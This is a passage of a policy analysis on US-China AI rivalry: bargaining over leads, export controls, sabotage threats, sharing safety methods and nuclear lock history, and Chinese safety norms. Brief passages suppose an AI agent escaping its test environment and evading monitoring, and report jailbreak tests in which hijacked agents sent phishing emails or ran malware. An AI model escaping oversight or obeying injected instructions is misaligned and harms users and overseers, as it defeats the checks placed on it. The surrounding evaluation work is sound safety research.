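Aschenbrenner wants the United States to wait until it is clearly winning before making China an offer. A serious problem with this plan is that China could no longer punish a broken promise by then, which would make the offer hard to believe. An earlier offer to keep the gap between the two countries fixed would be easier to believe, but the United States would have to stop trying to widen its lead.

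Payments work in some cases, such as when discoveries are so rare that the payments would last a long time anyway. Sharing has the clearest advantage when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off. Discoveries are coming quickly in 2026, but Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028. If that is right, even sharing may not persuade a follower, because it would receive only a few more discoveries before the leader won.

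The model also allows for cheating. In one version, the follower can do research in secret, and in another the leader can hide its discoveries. Stafford and Trager find that some deals survive either kind of secrecy. A follower may decide, for example, that secret research isn't worth the expense while the leader is giving it technology for free. When the leader can hide its discoveries, it shares one on each fixed date, but a run of bad luck can leave it with nothing to share. The follower can't tell this from cheating, so the deal collapses.

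### The nuclear bargain

The paper's historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the UN General Assembly approved in June 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology.

The original plan did not include this exchange. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to countries that lacked it. Many of those countries objected to being permanently divided from the countries that had nuclear weapons. The United States had reason to take them seriously, because a 1958 intelligence estimate had judged several of the objectors capable of building a bomb within a decade. The superpowers revised the draft from the second half of 1967, and Article IV of the treaty now commits its members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment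 and information for peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect in nuclear nonproliferation. Some countries were close enough to building a bomb to force a concession, while most were far enough away that they accepted civilian nuclear technology instead. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them.

It is uncertain how much the treaty itself limited the spread of nuclear weapons, because American protection also gave many allies less reason to want them. Dane Swango denies that the treaty was a trade at all, and notes that the United States was willing to share nuclear technology with some countries that stayed outside it. Several studies have found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons, though one of them also found that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely.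 The negotiations do show fairly clearly that the followers demanded and received technology in exchange for restraint.

China's position in AI differs from that of most countries that gave up nuclear weapons. It is a great power with no stronger ally to protect it, and it was one of the five states that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed to keep nuclear weapons. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that countries under a great power's protection will take risks that a great power would refuse. An AI deal would also need a clear line between what the follower may have and what it must not build. That line is hard to draw when the same model can help with both medicine and hacking.

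### A truce between equals

Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is. They wrote after DeepSeek released R1, when many Americans concluded that the United States had to race harder.

In one thought experiment, the winner of a ten-mile footrace gets $50 million and the loser gets a bullet in the head. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, while the opponent has the full ten miles to run, should probably run. If both runners start ten miles from the finish, they would do better to cancel the race.

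Their reasoning can be put in numbers. Let winning be worth W, losing cost L, and a truce be worth 0. A country with a chance p of winning expects pW − (1 − p)L from racing, so it prefers a truce if

p < L/(W + L).

If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, a country prefers a truce to racing until its chance of winning reaches 75 percent. Two evenly matched rivals, each with a 50 percent chance, would both accept a truce. But if winning is worth more than losing costs, even evenly matched rivals would race. The argument holds only if both governments fear defeat more than they want victory. That seems plausible if defeat means permanent domination, but less so if AI is a continuing contest in which the loser can recover.

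Goldstein and Salib add that each step ahead may be worth more than the one before, because a country can use better AI to speed up its growth and then invest the gains in still better AI. In that case, a country that is already well ahead gains the most from racing. Level rivals gain little from a small investment, and either can cancel out the other's investment by matching it. But a rival can match only the investments it notices. In the race models, both sides also have the most reason to cut corners on safety when the contest is close.

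Their conclusion differs from Stafford and Trager's partly because it concerns a different deal. They propose a joint laboratory with an American and a Chinese chief executive, and with profits and control divided equally. A follower gains from this deal however far behind it is, so only the leader has to be persuaded, which is easiest when its lead is small. In Stafford and Trager's sharing deal, the follower has to accept defeat, and it won't do so when it is nearly level with the leader.

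The effect of a lead on bargaining therefore depends on whether the deal would preserve it. A deal that preserves the lead is possible only if the follower has little hope of catching up and the leader still has something to fear. A truce on equal terms is possible only if the leader isn't confident of winning.

Anthropic expects a lead to bring leverage, and also calls having one a prerequisite for "favorable terms" with authoritarian states. A lead probably would improve the leader's terms in any deal the two countries reached. It could also make a deal less likely, because the leader would demand more and the follower might refuse. Anthropic doesn't say what the United States would offer in return, so it is hard to judge whether Beijing would accept.

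In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Goldstein and Salib argue that China won't accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They think Washington should therefore be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that binds both sides. This support for American pressure moves them closer to Anthropic's position. But if they are right about China, Stafford and Trager's bargain would fail however large or small the lead, and the United States would have to use its leverage to get an equal deal. It would have the least reason to do that when its lead was large, which is also when it would have the most leverage.

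### How long a truce could last

Even if both countries want a truce, each has to be able to respond if the other cheats. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how much time they would have to do so. In Gan's scenario, both countries stop making their models stronger but continue safety research. The follower is six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. If it secretly starts strengthening its models again, it soon runs short of new ideas to copy and needs 12 months to reach the leader's level, which gives the leader that long to find out and respond.

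Gan sets each country's payoff at 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 for a country that cheats without being caught in time. Monitoring finds a cheater at a rate of m per month, and w months are available for a response. Cheating is no better than pausing if m is at least ln(2.2/1.5)/w, or 0.383/w. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, and a pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept an m above 1.5/27, or 0.056. The deal can work only if at least 6.9 months are available for a response.

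The response time, w, is 12 months at the start of the pause. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so the later a country cheats, the faster it could catch up. The response time falls to 8.6 months after a year. At about month 19 it reaches 6.9 months, and from then on monitoring would cost more than the pause is worth. After two years it is down to 5.7 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the deal could last almost 32 months.

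Closer rivals have less time to catch each other cheating. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months. At the original cost of monitoring, a truce with that follower couldn't begin. This is the main difficulty for Goldstein and Salib, because the closest rivals also have the most reason to want a truce.

A longer catch-up time favours the leader's preferred policies. Halving the rate at which the leader's ideas spread to the follower would raise the catch-up time at the start of a pause from 12 months to 14.9. This is a reason to stop distillation that does not depend on forcing China to concede.

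But a lead can also shorten a deal. The original example assumes that each country would get half the control over AI if the race resumed. If the leader could expect 60 percent, the deal would last less than three months, because the follower would gain less from cooperating and be more tempted to cheat. A leader would want a rival that needs a long time to catch up but doesn't expect to do badly in a race, and it is hard to have both.

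Gan's numbers are illustrative, and some of the assumptions favor a bargain. The minimum level of monitoring has only a 32 percent chance of catching a cheater in time. To have a 90 percent chance at the start, the countries would need more than three times as much monitoring as either would pay for. The example also assumes that a cheater caught in time gains nothing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a cheater keeps the lead it built before its rival noticed, so deterring cheating would probably take even more monitoring.

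### What the leader could trade

Relaxing export controls is the most obvious concession the United States could offer. The controls give it leverage because China can't easily get the best chips elsewhere. Stafford and Trager argue more generally that restricting a technology's spread preserves the value of sharing it. A follower that can copy a leader's models or smuggle its chips has little reason to accept limits in return for them. Stricter enforcement could therefore make a bargain easier, if the leader is willing to relax the controls later.

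*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group in December 2026, estimates how such a trade would affect the American lead in computing power. In one scenario, Washington lets Chinese companies rent American computing power through large American cloud providers. In the other, it tightens the controls, stops smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 chips. The table shows how many times as much computing power the United States would have as China in 2030 in each scenario.

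| American policy | China's chipmaking grows slowly | China's chipmaking grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Trade access to compute | 5 times | 3 times |
| Tighten the controls | 17 times | 5 times |

If China's chipmaking grows slowly, China would have a strong reason to want a trade, but the United States would give up most of its advantage by making one. With faster growth, the United States would give up much less, but the offer would also be worth less to China. Beijing's reluctance over the H200 chip suggests that it may not offer much in return for access to chips even now.

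Rented computing power is safer for Washington to offer than chips because Washington could cut it off if China broke a deal. But Washington could also cut it off once it no longer needed Beijing's consent, just as a leader can stop payments to a follower. Chips inside China would preserve Beijing's ability to go back to racing, which would also make Washington more reluctant to provide them.

Anthropic doesn't propose trading the controls away, which is consistent with its aim of staying ahead. But a country that keeps a restriction permanently can't use its removal as an incentive. It could still offer something else, such as trade concessions, or promise not to add further controls.

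Politics at home also limits what a president can trade. Senate Democrats pressed Trump over his dealings with Xi in September, as Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports. Rhodium Group thinks Washington will most likely not commit fully to either trading access or enforcing the controls. That would make bargaining difficult, because Beijing could not rely on either the offer of access or the threat of enforcement.

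Jeffrey Ding argues in ChinAI that tighter controls undermine cooperation. His objection applies most to checks built into chips, which might report a chip's location or how much computing it does. American companies could add such checks to chips they sell to China, but not to chips that Chinese companies design for themselves. Ding has also warned that the controls could speed up China's own chipmaking and move its supply chains out of America's reach. The United States would then lose both leverage and a way to check compliance.

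Less expensive verification could help a truce last, since halving the cost of monitoring adds almost 13 months in Gan's example. But Ding doesn't show that China would accept American chips with built-in monitoring, which it has good reasons to distrust. In response to the other worry, Anthropic says that China's chipmakers remain far behind despite years of state investment. On present evidence, Anthropic seems right about the next year or two, and Ding's concern matters more for an agreement that has to last a decade.

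China's public response to the controls has been hostile. After Amodei called in September for continued limits, the foreign ministry urged cooperation and warned against confrontation, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Pushes Back Against Anthropic CEO's Call to Curb Its AI* (2026). A government preparing to bargain might say the same thing, so this is weak evidence that the controls have made a deal impossible.

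### Threatening sabotage

A follower that can't catch up may still be able to stop the leader by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a great power won't let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence, and will sabotage the rival's projects first, with cyberattacks or, if necessary, strikes on data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

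Stafford and Trager leave sabotage for future work. In their model, the follower's only threat is to resume racing, which weakens as the follower falls further behind. A threat of sabotage would presumably last longer, since a country two years behind in AI can still have skilled hackers and missiles. That threat might give even a leader that is far ahead a reason to bargain, making a deal possible at gaps where the model predicts a race.

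However, the threat has to be believable. Striking a nuclear power's data centres could start a war, and a cyberattack might cause only a short delay. The leader could also spread out its data centres or protect them better. The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weak because mutual assured destruction relies on the threat of retaliation, whereas here the follower has to be ready to attack before the leader has used any weapon.

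The follower would also have to know when to attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could easily disagree about who is ahead and by how much. The follower might attack a project that was nowhere near superintelligence, or wait until it was too late.

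A growing lead makes this danger worse. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that advanced AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, leaving the rival unable to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this, because countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence. But a government that believed it could lose its ability to retaliate might act quickly in a crisis, even if it was wrong. Goldstein and Salib worry that merely expecting a great leap in AI could lead either country to start a war before its rival pulled ahead.

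## Can a leader share its safety methods without giving away its lead?

In Stafford and Trager's bargain, the leader gives the follower many kinds of useful technology. A leader could instead share only what it knows about making AI safe, and ask for nothing in return. Doing so would serve its own interests, because an epidemic or a runaway AI that starts in a rival's country would threaten the leader's country too. But some safety methods also make AI more capable, and others reveal how the leader builds its AI.

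### What each practice reveals

**Release rules** reveal the least. They set out which abilities a developer considers dangerous, what it tests before a release, and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. Many American developers publish theirs, so Chinese labs can already read them.

**Incident reports** can reveal more. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles. The cases that never reach the news may be the most useful. If an AI agent breaks out of its test environment, other labs would benefit from a warning, but a full account would also describe what an unreleased model can do and how it got past the monitoring. Two governments could agree on what counts as an incident and what to report, without exchanging full accounts.

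**Test procedures** differ in how much they give away. The software that runs a test gives away very little, and the British government publishes its own, called Inspect. The questions can be more sensitive. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may itself contain knowledge about such weapons. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that a developer could use a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack. Testers also need techniques for getting a model to show everything it can do, and developers can use these too. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved results on many tasks, and developers later put it into the standing instructions of some reasoning models.

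**Safeguards against misuse** include filters that block dangerous requests and tools that monitor what a model is doing. Many of them work outside the model, so sharing them reveals little about how the leader trained it. But it does show an attacker what the leader looks for. For example, a lab that knew how American companies spot fraudulent accounts could better hide its distillation of their models.

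The details of **security measures** have to stay secret, but countries have long worked together on encryption standards while keeping their own systems private. Bucknall and colleagues suggest cooperating in the same way to protect model parameters, including on ways for an outsider to check the protection without seeing the parameters. Better security in Chinese labs would keep out criminals, but also American spies.

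**Alignment techniques**, which train a model to behave as its developers intend, reveal the most, because they are part of how the leader builds its models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers that people rate highly. This can make a model both more useful and better behaved, and it can teach Communist Party ideology as effectively as respect for freedom. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, looks safer to share. Amodei said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's. But RAND notes that discoveries in this field have occasionally inspired more efficient model designs, which would especially help labs that are short of chips.

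### The areas that look safest

Bucknall and colleagues consider four ways cooperation on safety research could go wrong. It could push forward the most advanced AI everywhere, or help the rival more than the leader. It could also expose secrets unrelated to AI, such as weak points in a country's computer networks, or let a hostile partner do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. The researchers then assess these risks in four areas of work.

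| Area | Main worry | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Verification (checking claims about AI systems or computing power) | Inspectors learn about chips and security systems, or a partner hides a backdoor | Develop the tools in the open and limit what inspectors can see |
| Protocols (shared rules and good practice) | Countries bend the standards to suit themselves | Keep to what both sides already know |
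| Infrastructure (shared software and computing power) | A partner uses it to build stronger or harmful AI | Share testing software first |
| Evaluations (testing what models can do) | Test methods help a rival improve dangerous abilities | Test less sensitive things, such as false or biased answers |

They judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas, without ruling out the other two. Verification lets both sides decide beforehand what the inspector will learn. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let others fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

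The paper assesses risks and leaves the benefits to later research, which limits what a government can conclude from it. Protocols are safe to share mainly because they contain what both sides already know, so the follower can't learn much from them. Verification could make a treaty possible, but counting a lab's chips doesn't make its models safer. A follower would probably gain most from good tests and alignment techniques, which are also among the riskiest to share.

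RAND also prefers to avoid technical matters. It suggests that American and Chinese experts discuss how to manage risks, where to draw "red lines" for dangerous behaviour, and how to run a safety institute. China might learn something from these talks, but RAND supports them mainly because experts who already know each other can cooperate faster in an emergency. That benefit is modest, but the leader gives up very little by holding such talks, and it can hold them whether its lead is two months or two years.

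Sheehan (2026) goes further in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. He thinks ways of testing for dangerous new abilities are among the most valuable things the two countries could exchange, and he would limit them to general discussion only if the technical details proved too risky to share. He calls his approach "AI safety in parallel" because each country would act for its own security whatever the other did. He also rejects trading looser chip controls for more safety work from China, because he thinks a government that treats safety as a concession will do it half-heartedly.

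### 25 percent safer, 2 percent more capable

Sheehan proposes a test for what to share. He writes that the United States would probably want even its adversaries to adopt a method that would make a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable.

Sharing safety methods seems to shorten the leader's lead only slightly. If a 2 percent gain in the rival's capability is equivalent to 2 percent more compute, the leader loses three to six days of its lead, the same as if it used 2 percent of its own compute to follow safety rules.

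The benefit depends on what the leader is afraid of. Let A be the harm it expects from accidents with the follower's AI, and D the harm it expects from the follower using that AI against it on purpose. Suppose both grow in proportion to the AI's capability. A method that makes the AI safer by a fraction s and more capable by a fraction c reduces the total harm if

D/A < (s − c + cs)/c.

With Sheehan's numbers, the right-hand side is 0.235/0.02, or about 12, so the leader should share the method unless it fears deliberate harm about 12 times as much as accidents. Other methods meet this condition less easily.

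| Safer by | More capable by | Worth sharing if D is less than |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2% | 12 × A |
| 10% | 2% | 4 × A |
| 25% | 10% | 1.8 × A |
| 25% | 25% | 0.25 × A |
| 10% | 10% | 0.1 × A |

Anthropic mainly fears what the Chinese government would do with the best AI. Someone with that fear could still share a method like Sheehan's, but should be wary of sharing one that improved safety and capability equally.

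The calculation assumes that the follower uses its AI no more than before. RAND doubts this, comparing safety methods to seatbelts and brakes, which let a driver go faster. If each use of a system becomes 25 percent less likely to cause an accident, a third more use brings the number of accidents back to where it started. An army might also trust a slightly safer system with decisions it would not have given to the old one. In the race model of Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, cutting the risk by about a quarter could be enough to make both sides stop waiting and deploy. The test therefore works best for a follower that is going to deploy its AI anyway.

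Open-weight models also weaken the case for sharing safety methods. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, and anyone who downloads one can try to train the safety out of it while keeping the extra capability.

The two percentages are also hard to know in advance. Suppose a method has a 95 percent chance of adding nothing to capability and a 5 percent chance of inspiring a new design that adds 50 percent. Its average effect is 2.5 percent, close to Sheehan's figure, but a leader that shared it would take a small risk of losing much of its lead. Interpretability may carry this kind of risk. A filter that works outside the model is much less likely to inspire such a design, so a cautious leader could share filters first.

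### The locks on nuclear weapons

The United States faced the same choice with permissive action links, or PALs, locks that stop a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code. In May 1962 President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, reviewed the locks then available for American weapons in Europe. Some were electromechanical devices that needed a preset number, and others were simple combination locks covering the socket for a plug that armed the bomb. Wiesner expected them to stop a mentally ill person and to deter soldiers from using a weapon without orders, but he didn't think they could fully protect a weapon that an enemy had captured.

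The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) records that Kennedy ordered locks for all the nuclear weapons stationed with NATO commands, including those of American forces. Wiesner put the cost at about $23 million and expected the work to take until August 1964. In March 1963, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the work the highest national priority.

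In the same period, the United States shared the locks' basic designs with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues, citing Jeffrey Ding's study *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), give two reasons why this was possible. Both countries could see the benefit of preventing an accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. It probably also helped that a Soviet engineer who understood the design would still have needed the code, or enough time with the weapon to get round the lock.

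China asked for the same help about 20 years later and didn't get it. Hecker, who directed Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, from 1986 to 1997, describes the request in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). Harold Agnew, an earlier director, visited China's nuclear test site in 1982 as a private citizen and brought back a request for help with PALs. Department of Energy officials refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought this very short-sighted. The legal reason also looks weak, since the treaty's ban on helping others to build nuclear weapons is meant to stop more countries from getting them, and China had tested its first bomb in 1964.

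The technology may have become harder to share by then. Wiesner had recommended building an improved lock into the electronics of all future weapons, and it would be difficult to explain such a lock without explaining part of the weapon. The same probably applies to AI, where a company can describe a separate filter more freely than a training method. But the United States could presumably have offered China the older locks, and Hecker gives no sign that anyone considered it.

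A second chance came in 1994, when Hecker's team visited China's weapons laboratories. The Americans concluded that the Chinese had designed their weapons mainly for reliability and depended on careful handling to keep them safe. The weapons apparently lacked a design feature that prevents a nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive inside goes off by accident. The Chinese scientists were particularly interested in working on weapons safety, and Hecker recommended it, but the State Department limited the programme to nonproliferation and the safeguarding of nuclear materials. Most officials in Washington worried about Chinese espionage and possible Chinese links to the weapons programmes of Pakistan and North Korea.

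RAND attributes the difference between the Soviet and Chinese cases to a lack of earlier contact between American and Chinese experts. That may be right for 1982, but it doesn't explain 1994 very well, because by then scientists from the two countries' laboratories had been visiting each other for more than a decade. Distrust in Washington seems to have mattered more. American officials also declined to share PALs with Pakistan, partly because they feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had better control over them.

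### What refusing cost

China's weapons advanced even though the United States refused to help. By 1994, Hecker's team thought Russia might already have helped China with PALs. In 1999 a congressional investigation, the Cox Report, accused China of stealing American warhead designs. The exchanges between the weapons laboratories ended, and the United States lost one of its few sources of information about the Chinese programme. China went on to build modern laboratories, which Hecker considers competitive with America's in most of the technologies for maintaining weapons without test explosions.

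Hecker championed the exchanges, so he isn't neutral. An official panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified information through espionage and this had probably sped up its work. But the panel advised against ending scientific contacts, which it thought could be valuable for safety.

The exchanges that survived, mostly with China's civilian institutes, did some good. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories helped China better protect radioactive materials at 11 facilities. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security. Experts from both countries still meet, most recently in July 2026, at a centre outside Beijing that the two countries opened together ten years ago.

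A programme that really is about safety can still add a great deal of capability, which should worry anyone who wants to share AI safety methods. Hecker writes that in 1994 the Chinese told him they needed a few more nuclear tests to improve safety. According to a recent history by Hui Zhang that Hecker cites, one of those tests took place during his visit and demonstrated the principles of an advanced warhead that later let China put several warheads on one missile. The tests of those years produced warheads that were lighter and smaller as well as safer.

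Hecker also came to believe that China's scientists cared less about particular facts than about how American laboratories chose problems, trained young scientists, and checked computer models against experiments. He thinks such knowledge lasts much longer than any technical secret. RAND, like Bucknall and colleagues, treats talks about organisation and good practice as the safer kind, and both are probably right about the next year or two. But if Hecker is right, an AI lab that explained how it runs its safety research might be giving away some of its longest-lasting knowledge.

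### Would a larger lead make sharing easier?

A fixed loss matters less when the lead is large. If an exchange gives the follower something worth two weeks of progress, the leader loses 8 percent of a six-month lead but only 2 percent of a 24-month lead.

The loss may grow with the lead, though, because a follower that is further behind has more to learn from the same document. If an exchange closes 5 percent of whatever gap exists, the leader loses nine days of a six-month lead and more than five weeks of a 24-month lead. The share lost is the same however large the lead is, so being further ahead wouldn't make sharing any safer.

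Time is a better argument for a large lead. A leader that is 24 months ahead will have had two years' experience with a dangerous ability before the follower's models acquire it. It can work out how to test for that ability, find the mistakes in its tests, and hand them over before the follower needs them. By then the tests would concern models two years old and would reveal little about its current work. With a six-month lead, those tests might still be among its newest and most sensitive. A leader could adopt this as a rule, sharing methods suited to the models the follower is about to build and keeping back those for its own latest ones. (The Soviet case shows that a delay isn't always necessary, since the locks were new when the United States shared them.)

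Even if a leader could share its safety methods without losing its lead, it might not want to. RAND argues that even a lead of a few months could be an important advantage, especially if AI progress speeds up. A government that believes this has a reason not to share, whatever the size of its lead. Trump gave the American lead as his reason for not opening up to China. The leader may also see less need to help a follower with much weaker AI, because that follower is less likely to cause a catastrophe soon.

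A large gap also makes an exchange one-sided, and so harder to defend. After the Cox Report, a Chinese general would resume contact between the weapons laboratories only if the United States stated in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The head of the American nuclear weapons agency could get officials in the Bush administration to agree that it had been legal, but not that it had benefited the United States. Hecker notes that American scientists had worked with the Russians as equals, while China clearly had more to learn.

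Nuclear weapons offer a rough comparison. The United States shared its weapon locks with the Soviet Union but refused them to China, which was much further behind. The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests, the Soviet Union 715 and China about 45. Two cases can't prove that a large lead discourages sharing, and the United States also had more reason to fear a Soviet accident because the Soviet arsenal was larger than China's. But the two cases don't support the idea that a leader shares more readily when it is further ahead.

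### If the follower has the better method

All of this assumes safety methods pass from the leader to the follower. Sheehan thinks the next breakthrough in testing or safety may just as well come from China, whose researchers have been very inventive with far less computing power. In that case, a leader that ended the exchange to protect its lead would lose access to a method it needed.

AI research has already benefited from work done in China. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's research laboratory there introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced the field. Although the laboratory belonged to an American company rather than a rival, its work shows that important ideas can come from Chinese researchers. China has also been the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, when it overtook Britain. RAND and Sheehan think the United States could also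 learn from China's experience of regulating AI, including its rules on reporting incidents.

Anthropic could answer that the most important safety research needs access to the strongest models, so most of it will happen in the leading country. That may be true of work on the newest dangers, but it is less true of methods that researchers can develop on smaller or open-weight models. A lab with few chips also has more reason to look for safety methods that need little computing power. An American company could copy such a method from a published Chinese paper without any agreement between governments, but it would need to contact the researchers to learn what they had left out, such as which versions had failed.

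## Would a rival accept norms written by the leader?

A Chinese lab can copy an American safety filter without agreeing to anything. A safety norm requires at least a loose agreement, in which each side expects the other to follow a practice such as testing a model for weapons-related knowledge before releasing it. Anthropic expects, in the good scenario of its *2028* paper, that a large lead would give democracies "critical breathing room" to set the rules and norms for frontier AI. It also expects a lead to increase American influence over AI safety in China, but explains little about how that influence would reach a Chinese lab or ministry.

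### Persuasion, pressure and imitation

A rival may adopt a norm because someone persuades it that the danger is real. It may give in to pressure, or accept the norm in exchange for something it wants. It may also copy the leading companies because customers and engineers come to expect the same practices from everyone.

A capability lead is most useful for putting pressure on a rival, as long as the rival needs chips or models that the leader controls. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a lab that tests its models because of this pressure is testing them well.

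A lead helps a little with persuading a rival, because persuasion depends on evidence and the leader's labs run into new dangers first. But the same evidence can also scare the rival into speeding up. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who reacted to Mythos, its model with unusual hacking ability, by writing that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted "a fully automatic Gatling gun". Someone who sees an American model that way will probably want one too, whatever its makers publish about testing.

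Whether a rival copies a company's norms probably depends more on that company's reputation and market share than on how many months ahead it is. The company with the best model often has both, but a company that is behind can win customers with a cheap model.

### How far practice differs

Anthropic argues that Chinese researchers' growing concern about safety has not produced safety practices as good as those in American labs. Its first evidence is that, as of 2025, only three of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This counts only published results, so a lab that tests its models privately looks the same as one that never tests. The Chinese government does require labs to register and test their models, but those rules began as controls on information, so passing the tests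 may show little about weapons risks.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compares how three DeepSeek models and four American ones behave. CAISI's testers sent the models overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's refusals. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94 percent of the requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely than the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from a user's task. In simulation, some of the diverted agents sent phishing emails or ran malware.

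The difference is too large to dismiss, but it comes from one jailbreak, and a determined attacker would try several. CAISI also has a political assignment. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented these results as proof that "American AI dominates".

The pattern seems to have continued. Anthropic cites an independent assessment from April 2026, which found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than American frontier models did. The danger depends not only on refusals but also on how much the answers would help someone build a weapon. More recently, *Security Stress Test* found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request made directly, but that unskilled attackers could get past its safeguards almost every time.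 DeepSeek seems to have accepted that a model should refuse such requests, but not to have done the harder work of making its safeguards difficult to bypass.

The divide looks less national when comparisons include more companies. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* presents results from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that tracked models from 15 developers around the world in 2025. On its measure of safeguards, 40 percent of models scored above 80 and 20 percent scored below 60. Only Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT families consistently stayed above 80. The comparison also included Google's models, so consistently strong safeguards were not yet standard even among American companies, in the leading country.

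The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) placed no Chinese company in its top three, but its reviewers praised several practices that Chinese law requires, including incident reporting and labels on AI-generated content. They thought these made Chinese companies more accountable than Western ones on some indicators. By the following summer, the five main American developers had published or updated fuller safety frameworks. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) connects this with approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union, so American companies, too, seem to adopt safety norms faster when a law is coming. It also notes that the frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and truly independent audits.

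### What Chinese companies have copied

In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed AI Safety Commitments. The Carnegie Endowment found these very similar to the promises developers were making internationally, although the signatories presented their commitments as a domestic initiative. The companies seem to have imitated the international promises, and the domestic label may have made that easier.

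China has also created a counterpart to the West's AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls it pivotal for the country's governance of frontier AI. Britain opened the first such institute, so China was following an international practice more than an American one.

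The clearest recent case is Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3. In August 2026, Z.ai warned that the new model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the parameters for two weeks of testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Four months earlier, Anthropic had limited its Mythos model to selected partners. Z.ai's precaution was weaker. Its restriction was temporary, while OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before using their most capable hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

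Z.ai took this step when its model was nearly as good at hacking as the American ones. A lab has no use for a precaution against hacking until its models can hack, so labs copy such precautions when they are closing the gap in the relevant ability. If American labs had a 24-month lead, Chinese labs might copy the same precaution two years after the Americans adopted it. That delay would do little harm if the danger also arrived two years later, but it means cases like Z.ai's can't show that a larger lead produces more copying.

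Z.ai may also have had other reasons. Lawfare notes that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said sanctions are "on the table" in the dispute over Chinese open models. A company might delay a release to avoid them. China's own AI regulator warned in September of loss of control and biological risks, according to the list of briefings in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. The October briefings report that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Kimi was curbing the use of its models for cyberattacks.

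### Rules China wrote for itself

China took little of its binding AI regulation from the United States, which had no comparable national law to copy. Sheehan calls China's rules the most extensive and detailed AI regulations in the world. The government began by regulating online information and has since used the same regulatory system to require labels on AI-generated content and to regulate companion chatbots. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a rule that permits companion services in principle but forbids AI partners for children. These are domestic concerns, and China would probably have acted on them whichever country led in AI.

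China's rules cover catastrophic risks in less detail. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but no new legal duties, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Most of the government's official thinking on such risks is in a voluntary document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, first issued in 2024.

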